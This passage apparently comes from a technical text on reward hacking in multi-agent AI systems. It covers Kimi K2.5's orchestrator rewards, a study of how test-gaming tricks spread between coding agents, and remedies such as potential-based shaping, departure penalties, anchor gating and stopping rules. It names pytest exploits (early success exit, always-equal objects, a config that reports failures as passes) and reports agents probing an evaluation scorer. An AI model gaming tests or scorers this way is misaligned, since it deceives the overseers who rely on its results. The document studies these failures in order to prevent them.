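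Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, schedules other agents with two tools, one that creates a subagent and one that gives it a task. In a demonstration in Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a user supplied 24 hours of computer game footage in 32 videos and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per video, and each wrote its findings to a file. The orchestrator then read the files, started nine more subagents to cut short clips, and built the page.

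This is a scheduling problem because the orchestrator decides which work runs where and when. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, the orchestrator could not choose clips until the subagents had analysed the videos. Splitting a task also adds work, because the orchestrator has to write instructions and read reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists over-decomposition, or splitting a task too finely, as a typical failure of orchestrators, and describes a single agent as more efficient for simple tasks whose steps run in sequence.

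Because an orchestrator can create subtasks freely, any reward that counts subagents or subtasks is easy to inflate.

### Rewarding parallel work

Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot says it did this because training many agents together can be unstable and because it is hard to assign credit, since a correct final answer does not mean that every subagent did its part well. Team rewards have the same credit assignment problem, and Moonshot avoids much of it by training only one agent.

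The orchestrator could still settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. Feedback on parallel work arrives late and is unreliable, so an agent may never discover a good way to divide a task. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting subagents. That reward invites a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. To prevent this, Moonshot also rewards the orchestrator when subagents finish their subtasks. The full formula is

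reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × finish rate + performance

where *parallelism* rewards starting subagents, *finish rate* rewards completed subtasks, and *performance* measures success on the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training, so that only performance counts at the end.

Moonshot does not publish the weights or the exact form of the first two terms, so the figures below are invented. Parallelism is the number of subagents divided by ten, and finish rate is the share of subtasks completed, each with a starting weight of 0.2. Performance is the chance of a correct answer.

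| What the orchestrator does | Subagents | Finish rate | Performance | Reward without the finish term | Full reward | Reward after fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | – | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task sensibly | 4 | 90% | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Starts ten subagents that finish nothing | 10 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gives ten subagents trivial subtasks | 10 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

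Without the finish term, creating ten useless subagents earns slightly more reward than dividing the task sensibly. Adding the term fixes this if the useless subagents leave their subtasks unfinished. But it also rewards assigning trivial subtasks, such as restating the question, and that strategy now earns the most.

The finish term could have other side effects. If the training program accepts a subagent's own report that a subtask is complete, the orchestrator could learn to write instructions that make subagents declare success early. The orchestrator could also improve its finish rate by never delegating the hard parts. The selfish reward in Tumer and Lawson's network was also a success rate, so it had a similar weakness. Moonshot does not report any of these behaviours.

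Fading out both terms is probably the stronger safeguard. In the example, once only performance counts, the sensible division earns the most, but handing out trivial subtasks earns the same as working alone, so the final reward doesn't discourage it. An orchestrator that had learned to do this earlier in training would stop only if it found a better strategy or if using extra subagents had some other drawback.

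### Counting only the longest path

Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt, and it measures length in *critical steps* instead of total steps. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually in a single step, and may start a group of subagents that run at the same time. The stage lasts until the slowest of them has finished, so

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

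This is close to makespan, measured in steps instead of hours. Suppose a research question has four parts that take 20, 6, 5 and 5 steps. The orchestrator needs one step to start any subagents and one to write the answer.

| Plan | Subagents | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does everything | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| One subagent takes the longest part, another takes the rest | 2 | 38 | 22 |
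| One subagent per part | 4 | 38 | 22 |
| One per part, plus six that repeat a five-step part | 10 | 68 | 22 |
| One per part, with the longest part split in half | 5 | 38 | 12 |

Going from two subagents to ten saves no time, because the 20-step part still takes 20 steps. Only splitting that part shortens the attempt.

The orchestrator could not finish alone within a limit of 25 critical steps, but any of the other plans would fit. The limit therefore encourages parallel work even after the reward for starting subagents has faded. Moonshot strengthened this effect by choosing training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as wide searches and large batches of downloads. The prompts for these tasks did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

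*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes critical steps as penalising this kind of false parallelism. However, a useless subagent makes the measure worse only if it runs longer than every other subagent in its stage. Otherwise, it leaves the measure unchanged. The six duplicates raise the total work from 38 steps to 68, but the critical steps stay at 22.

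An operator who pays for every step would want to penalise the orchestrator for total work as well. Moonshot rewarded K2.5 for using fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) elsewhere in its training, but the orchestrator's published formula has no such term. The critical-steps measure also assumes that all the subagents can run at once. On a busy cluster, the duplicates would take machine time from the useful subagents, and the real delay would grow while the measure stayed the same.

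### Moonshot's own results

All published results for K2.5's orchestrator come from its developer, Moonshot. The company compared the model's performance on three sets of tasks when it worked alone and when it directed subagents.

| Test | What it involves | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Difficult research questions on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | Gathering many items from many sources | 72.7% | 79.0% |
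| Moonshot's in-house test | Large searches, downloads, reading and writing | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp seems overstated, because the single agent in that comparison failed automatically if it filled its context window. When it could discard old text and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. The agents also had unequal step budgets, since each BrowseComp subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own. Moonshot designed the in-house tasks to favour parallel work.

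On WideSearch, Moonshot reports that using subagents cut the time needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 3 to 4.5, with the largest savings at the highest quality. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes the same figures as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into time savings of up to 4.5 times. The speed-up is therefore measured in critical steps, the same quantity that the training limited, and does not show how much total work the subagents did. In the same announcement, Moonshot also claims an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speed-up.

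Moonshot did not publish an ablation of the reward, in which terms are removed one at a time, so it is unclear how common spurious parallelism was, or whether the finish term or the fading of the two extra rewards did more to stop it. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. The extra rewards were shrinking over the same period, so the orchestrator was probably not starting subagents only to collect them. But the limit on critical steps also favoured parallel work, and its effect can't be separated from that of the rewards using the training curves.

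Moonshot reports that K2.6, the successor to K2.5, supports up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* takes these figures from product material and does not treat them as a reproducible claim about training. The figures do not show whether Moonshot changed the reward, and spurious parallelism would inflate the number of subagents.

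### How one agent's cheating spreads

Keeping the subagents fixed while the orchestrator trains stops them from learning new ways to cheat, but a subagent may already know how, and other agents can copy it by reading its work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult programming problems.

An agent's program had to pass tests run by pytest, a standard Python tool, which loaded the agent's files alongside its own. This allowed three known tricks. The program could end the test process with a success code before any test failed, or return an object that counts as equal to everything. The agent could also add a settings file that made pytest report failed tests as passed.

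Hu and colleagues also ran each program through a stricter checker that blocked all three tricks. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones. They inspected 400 of these confirmed hacks by hand, and all 400 were hacks. The label misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program.

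They produced agents that cheat by training small open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents about the testing environment, then rewarding the models for passing the weak tests. The models learned to use the tricks even though the documents described them as misaligned behaviour. Two of these models became the "sources". The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the settings file, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly used the early exit. Models trained with only the documents or only reinforcement learning spread almost no cheating.

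Hu and colleagues then showed programs from a source to fourteen other models and asked each to solve 163 new problems. They told the models that the programs were a team's solutions to other tasks and had passed the grader. In a separate test, a source and a target worked side by side for twelve rounds, and the target could read a shared memory of both agents' earlier programs and test results. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of the target's own programs that were confirmed hacks.

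| Target | After ten programs from the settings-file source | After ten programs from the early-exit source | Shared memory with the settings-file source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
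| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Six of the other seven models stayed below 1% in the first of these tests. Hu and colleagues think the settings file spread more easily than the bare exit command because it looks like part of a reusable test setup, while the command has no obvious connection to the problem.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model would refuse to cheat, because some models may not recognise the trick or be able to reproduce it. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it could revise failed programs after seeing the test errors. With revisions allowed and programs from the settings-file source, it produced at least one hack on 14.5% of the problems after three examples and on 24.9% after ten. These rates cover only problems on which its first attempt had failed, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

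Cheating also spread through written plans, which are closer than programs to what an orchestrator sends its subagents. When the settings-file source wrote the plans, Llama-3.3-70B produced hacks on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt and on 40.9% when both agents could revise their work after a failure. Both rates were zero with a clean planner. The same model had copied no hacks from that source's programs, so a model that resists hacks in one form may still adopt them in another.

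### Why cheating spreads further on hard problems

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues passed programs along a chain of six agents based on the same model. Each agent saw only those of the previous agent's programs that had passed the weak tests, so the original source influenced only the first agent directly. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that the model solved honestly no more than half the time, hacking persisted in several chains and grew in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that began with the early-exit source.

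Hacks make up a larger share of passing programs on hard problems, because fewer honest attempts pass. Suppose 2% of the shared programs are hacks and each agent sees five programs. About 10% of the time, one of the five is a hack. If the agent copies the hack in one out of ten of those cases, 1% of its attempts are hacks. On easy problems, where 80% of honest attempts pass, hacks make up about 1.2% of the passing programs that go to the next agent. On hard problems, where 20% of honest attempts pass, they make up about 5%.

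Hu and colleagues express this as a *propagation factor*:

propagation factor = (programs seen × chance of hacking after seeing one hack) / chance of passing without seeing any

A small share of hacks shrinks from one agent to the next if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the example, the factor is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.625 on the easy problems and 2.5 on the hard ones. The hacks spread because the weak tests determine which programs the next agent receives, even though none of the models in the chain is being trained.

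The hacks also changed along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Later agents placed the exit command inside otherwise normal code and justified it in comments that became more persuasive along the chain. Ten programs from a sixth agent led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 87.1% of its own programs, compared with 15.6% for ten programs from the original source.

### Sending work to the agent that cheats

An orchestrator can make reward hacking worse even if it doesn't cheat. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators choose one of four programming agents for each problem, with instructions to solve the problems correctly and keep costs down. One of the four was a source. The orchestrator could see each agent's earlier programs and its record on the weak tests. Several orchestrators chose the source more often than a clean version of the same model with the same name and description. The preference also appeared when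 the orchestrators had no information about the models' size or cost.

These orchestrators probably used the test record as a proxy for ability. Suppose a source has passed the tests on 18 of 20 problems but solved only 2, while an honest agent has passed and solved 12 of 20. Their pass rates are 90% and 60%, so each problem the orchestrator moves from the honest agent to the source raises the expected pass rate but lowers the expected number of problems solved. If the agents share their programs, each move also exposes the others to more hacks.

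Having several agents try the same problem was a partial remedy. In one experiment, a source and three clean agents each wrote a program, and another clean agent combined their work. The final program was almost never a hack if at least one of the three clean programs had passed. Some hacks survived if none had, most often when Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro combined the programs. Redundancy therefore helps least on hard problems, where hacks also spread most easily.

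The experiments cover three known tricks in Python, and Hu and colleagues trained the sources in a way that made cheating likely. The rates show how readily cheating can spread, but they don't measure how often it spreads in commercial systems. Agents outside such experiments have also targeted scoring systems. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

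### Code review

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of code review, with the settings-file source as the planner. In the first, the programming agent had to consider whether its program solved the problem or bypassed the tests, then resubmit it. This reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still produced some hacks.

In the second, a separate agent reviewed each program and blocked most of the hacks. When the programming agent could try again after a rejection, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks in the delivered programs, several to nearly zero. But even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. A reviewer that rejected everything would also stop every hack, so an operator has to track both missed hacks and wrongly rejected solutions.

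Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests. Withholding that result is therefore safer, since the review is supposed to check whether the result can be trusted. An orchestrator could also weaken the review if it were rewarded for finished subtasks and could choose the reviewer, because it would gain by choosing a lenient one.

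## Ways to keep the metric tied to the system's purpose

Difference rewards can align an agent's reward with the system objective, but they can't fix a flawed objective. This section covers four other remedies. An operator can give agents learning hints that leave the goal unchanged, keep them close to a trusted scheduler, reward several metrics together, or monitor a measure that isn't used in training.

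The same example cluster can illustrate all four. Its operator rewards learning agents for keeping machines busy. An hour of useful work on a machine is worth 1 to the operator, an idle hour is worth 0, and an hour of duplicate work is worth −1 because it wastes electricity. The agents can raise their reward by running duplicates.

### Hints that agents can't collect in a loop

Agents can sometimes collect shaping rewards in a loop, as the CoastRunners boat did. A bonus for each job started has the same flaw if agents can also stop jobs.

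Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based rewards prevent this. With discounting included, the extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the value, or *potential*, that the designer gives state s, and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Let the potential be the number of jobs that are running or finished, and let γ be 0.9. On an empty cluster, starting a job earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stopping it one step later costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the loop earns nothing.

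Over an endless run, the potentials of all later states cancel in the same way. The extra rewards add up to −Φ(starting state) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to miss. If every training run stops at a fixed time, the potential of the last state doesn't cancel, and an agent can gain by starting jobs just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero fixes this. The formula must also use the same discount factor as the learning method. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of multi-agent training, used a discount factor of 1 in the formula and mostly 0.95 for learning. With that mismatch, an agent on the empty cluster would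 gain 0.05 each time it started and stopped a job. *SAT-MARL* reported that the effect was negligible in its own tests.

Potential-based reward shaping gives a weaker guarantee when there are many agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the extra reward changes the return of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so the agent's best response stays the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that other forms of extra reward can change the equilibria in some games.

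Potential-based shaping rewards may lead agents to a different equilibrium from the one they would have reached without them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common learning methods, adding these rewards is the same as giving the agent initial estimates of how good each state is. Those estimates affect what the agent tries first, and therefore what the other agents learn from.

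Devlin and Kudenko tested potential-based bonuses in a small game. One agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without bonuses, agents learned to coordinate 72% of the time. Potential-based bonuses that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, and ones that favoured miscoordination lowered it to 0%. In the second case, the agents settled on the safe option, because miscoordination is not an equilibrium. When a bonus that was not potential-based rewarded miscoordination, the agents did learn to miscoordinate.

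The early proofs also assume that each state's potential stays fixed during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends their guarantee to potentials that change. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this extension to reward cooperating agents using estimates of their contributions, which change during training.

Potential-based shaping adds hints to an agent's reward without creating a new mismatch with the system objective, but it does not correct an existing mismatch. On the example cluster, the agents would still learn to run duplicates, perhaps sooner. In the ten-job example, nine or ten selfish jobs would still end up on server A.

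### Staying close to a trusted scheduler

An operator often has an older scheduler that works acceptably, and its records show how the metric relates to the goal under ordinary conditions. Limiting how far the agents' decisions depart from the older scheduler's can keep the agents in conditions where that relationship holds.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted "base policy". A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This gives operators a practical threshold, since they should return to the old scheduler if the new one does worse. The definition is also less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a single pair of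 policies can make a proxy hackable.

To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy:

penalised reward = proxy − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the mix of visited state-action pairs has changed. It is 1 less than the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's new share squared divided by its old share.

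On the example cluster, suppose the mix consists of three kinds of machine-hour. Under the trusted scheduler, r is 0.92 and σ is 0.50.

| Scheduler | Idle | Useful | Duplicate | Busy share (proxy) | Penalised reward | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Packs jobs better | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Runs duplicates | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

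Running duplicates scores higher on the proxy alone, but better packing scores higher on the penalised reward. Running duplicates makes duplicate hours fifty times as common, which raises χ² to 24.5, compared with 0.16 for better packing. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, which in this example guarantees that better packing adds at least 0.14 per hour. The actual gain is 0.20.

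### Why the limit covers states as well as actions

Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise departures from an earlier model, but they compare only the actions each model would choose, and small differences in action can add up. In the blood glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, suppose a trusted scheduler starts a waiting large job with probability 10% at each decision, and a new scheduler does so with probability 1%. Most of their decisions would be the same, but the average large job would wait for about 100 decisions instead of 10.

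Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on actions alone can't generally guarantee a minimum true reward. They tested both kinds of limit on tasks from Pan and colleagues, though in their glucose task the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID response | Blood glucose (thousands) |
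|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The limit on states and actions prevented hacking in all three tasks. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the COVID task. For each method, these results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and an operator who lacks that reward can't choose the strength this way.

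In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat every reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy as a possible true reward, and train the policy for the worst of them. This gives a tighter guarantee, and the guaranteed gain from better packing on the example cluster rises from 0.14 to 0.18. In experiments on the same kinds of task, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward.

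Liu and colleagues' method still needs a value for r, the assumed correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee may fail.

Neither guarantee covers states that the trusted scheduler never visits, because its records contain no evidence about them. In theory, the penalty for entering such a state is infinite, but both methods estimate the change in visits with a neural network trained to tell the two policies apart, and that estimate can be too low. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some unfamiliar states, and that training the network more thoroughly reduced this.

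With many agents, the operator has to measure the whole system's departure. If 100 agents act independently and each has a χ² of only 0.01, their combined χ² is 1.01^100 − 1, or about 1.7. A limit that looks strict for each agent can therefore let the cluster enter very unusual states.

This remedy reduces the harm when the system objective differs from what people want, and it can also reduce the harm from a flawed agent reward. But it also preserves the trusted scheduler's faults. If that scheduler has always made large jobs wait too long, a policy that treats them much better will look suspicious because it departs from the scheduler's usual behaviour.

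### Rewarding several metrics at once

When one metric leaves something out, designers can add another. This can narrow the gap between the system objective and what people want, but agents may pursue whichever metric is easier to improve.

Suppose the operator gives one point for finishing a job on time and one for using little electricity. An agent that leaves its machine off always earns the electricity point, so its average reward is 1. An agent that runs the job uses too much electricity to earn that point and meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3. Training therefore favours leaving the machine off. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a common training method leads to this outcome in a simplified model, even if the agent initially favours the harder goal. The result applies to any rule that treats the two metrics symmetrically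 and rewards success on just one of them.

Weighting punctuality at 0.9 and electricity at 0.1 gives running the job a higher average reward (0.27) than leaving the machine off (0.1), but the training method can cancel the weights. It generates a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of eight attempts is on time and four save electricity, the rewards of 0.1 and 0 become +1 and −1, as they would if electricity had a weight of 0.9. The smaller weight therefore has no effect on the hardest tasks, where no attempt is on time. DeepRM's training subtracts the average without dividing, so it would not cancel the weights.

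Li and colleagues tested this on language models solving mathematics problems. One experiment gave a bonus for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Another imitated a flawed grader by giving a bonus for negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows how often two sizes of the Qwen3 model got at least one of four attempts right.

| Training reward | Larger model, brevity bonus | Average length in tokens | Larger model, negative-answer bonus | Smaller model, negative-answer bonus |
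|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| Constraint | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 49.4% |

When the rewards were summed with equal weights and included a brevity bonus, the larger model learned to guess without working out the answer. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights protected the larger model, but not the smaller one, from the negative-answer bonus. When Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that bonus for the smaller model, lower weights delayed the collapse but none prevented it.

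The constraint method, which adapts an existing technique for limiting how far training pushes each reward, also failed. Laidlaw and colleagues object to constraints more generally because the designer still has to choose the right limits and weights.

### Making one metric a condition for the others

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one metric the "anchor" and rewards the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With one other metric, and with both scored 0 or 1, the reward is

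reward = anchor × (1 + λ × other metric) / (1 + λ)

In the experiments, λ was 1, so an attempt earned 1 for satisfying both metrics, 0.5 for satisfying only the anchor, and 0 for satisfying only the other metric. When punctuality is the anchor, an agent that leaves its machine off earns 0.

In the brevity test on the larger model, this method lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, but it shortened the answers by 44%. It also prevented collapse in programming tasks, where a bonus for fast programs had taught models to write fast but wrong ones.

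To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each metric alone and select the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect training on an easily gamed metric to push the model quickly towards some unusual trick. The procedure selected correctness in every setting tested, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. For a scheduler already tuned for low slowdown, further training on slowdown might change little, so the procedure could select slowdown, the metric that most needs checking.

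Gating also needs one metric that clearly takes priority. It suits a cluster where late results are worthless, but not one where response time and fairness between users both matter and neither comes first. If the priority metric is flawed, the agents can still game it.

### Stopping when an independent measure falls

An operator can also keep one measure out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop optimising. Unlike the early-stopping rule based on the angle between two rewards, this doesn't require an estimate of how far apart the proxy and the goal are, but the operator can't react until the measure has fallen.

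*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a cluster where customers train language models. The training jobs, rather than the scheduler, are at risk of reward hacking. Many of them use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from scores given by a second model that predicts human preferences. The scores can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

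EvalStop checks separate test scores at regular checkpoints. When an RLHF job's score falls twice in a row, the scheduler stops the job, frees its processors and keeps the best saved version. An ordinary scheduling rule then determines what runs next.

Zhang and colleagues compared EvalStop with simpler rules in simulations of 200 jobs, 80% of which used RLHF. The underlying scheduler favoured jobs with the shortest estimated time remaining. "Wasted computing" is the share of computing spent on jobs after their test scores had peaked.

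| Stopping rule | Mean completion time | Wasted computing | Over-optimised jobs caught | Stops that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 1,124 minutes | 34.5% | 0% | – |
| Stop every RLHF job halfway | 622 minutes | 14.9% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 1,093 minutes | 32.4% | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| EvalStop | 1,018 minutes | 26.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Stopping every RLHF job halfway gives the best completion time and the least waste, but it ruins jobs that were still improving. A learning scheduler that could stop jobs and was rewarded only for completion time might learn to do this.

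Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.5% for EvalStop, which they describe as the share of healthy RLHF jobs stopped by mistake. By that description, the rule that stops every RLHF job should have a rate of 100%, but they report only 64.5%. The figures fit better if the rate covers all jobs that were not over-optimised, including other kinds of training. In that case, if EvalStop's mistakes all affected RLHF jobs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy ones.

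All these results come from simulated jobs with artificial training curves. Zhang and colleagues assumed that 60% of RLHF jobs would become over-optimised, with test scores that peak and then fall. In the remaining 40%, the scores rise to the end apart from random noise. Real jobs may be harder to tell apart, for example if scores fall temporarily and then recover. When Zhang and colleagues varied the assumed share of over-optimised jobs from 20% to 80%, at least 89% of EvalStop's stops were correct. With the noisiest test scores they tried, 81% of its stops were correct and it caught 70% of the over-optimised jobs. They consider a test on real training records the main missing step.

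Testing after every 5% of a job's progress saved 24% of the planned computing, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because few jobs had time for two falls in a row.

The same method could monitor a learning scheduler. An operator might train agents on slowdown, check every week how long large jobs wait, and restore an earlier policy if the wait grows two weeks in a row. The check could reveal a flawed objective or flawed agent rewards, but not which agents caused the problem, so the operator might have to roll all of them back. Restoring the policy also can't recover the time delayed jobs have already lost.

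If an operator retrains the agents until one version passes the weekly check, the check becomes another proxy, and passing it means less.

### What an operator needs for each remedy

On the example cluster, the remedies require different information and affect the duplicates differently.

| Remedy | What the operator must know or measure | Effect on duplicate work |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Which states represent progress, and the discount factor used in training | None; agents still gain by running duplicates |
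| Limit on departure | A record of the states the trusted scheduler visits, and how well busy time correlates with useful work in that record | Large increases stop paying if the estimates are accurate |
| Several metrics with an anchor | Which metric comes first, and whether each job satisfies it during training | Duplicates earn nothing if the anchor detects them |
| Independent measure | The amount of useful work in regular samples, and which earlier policy to restore | Duplicates continue until the measure falls and the operator acts |

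Of the four methods, only shaping needs no information about useful work, so it can't discourage duplicate jobs. An anchor needs the most information, because the training program must check every job for duplication.

Monitoring and limiting departure can both work from samples. If the operator inspects 100 random machine-hours, a rise in duplicates from 1% to 50% will be obvious, but a rise from 1% to 3% would add only about two duplicate hours, which could easily be chance.

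The operator could use the same inspections to estimate the correlation for a limit, test whether an anchor detects duplicates, and decide when to roll back. But the rollback decision needs a sample of hours that were not used for tuning.
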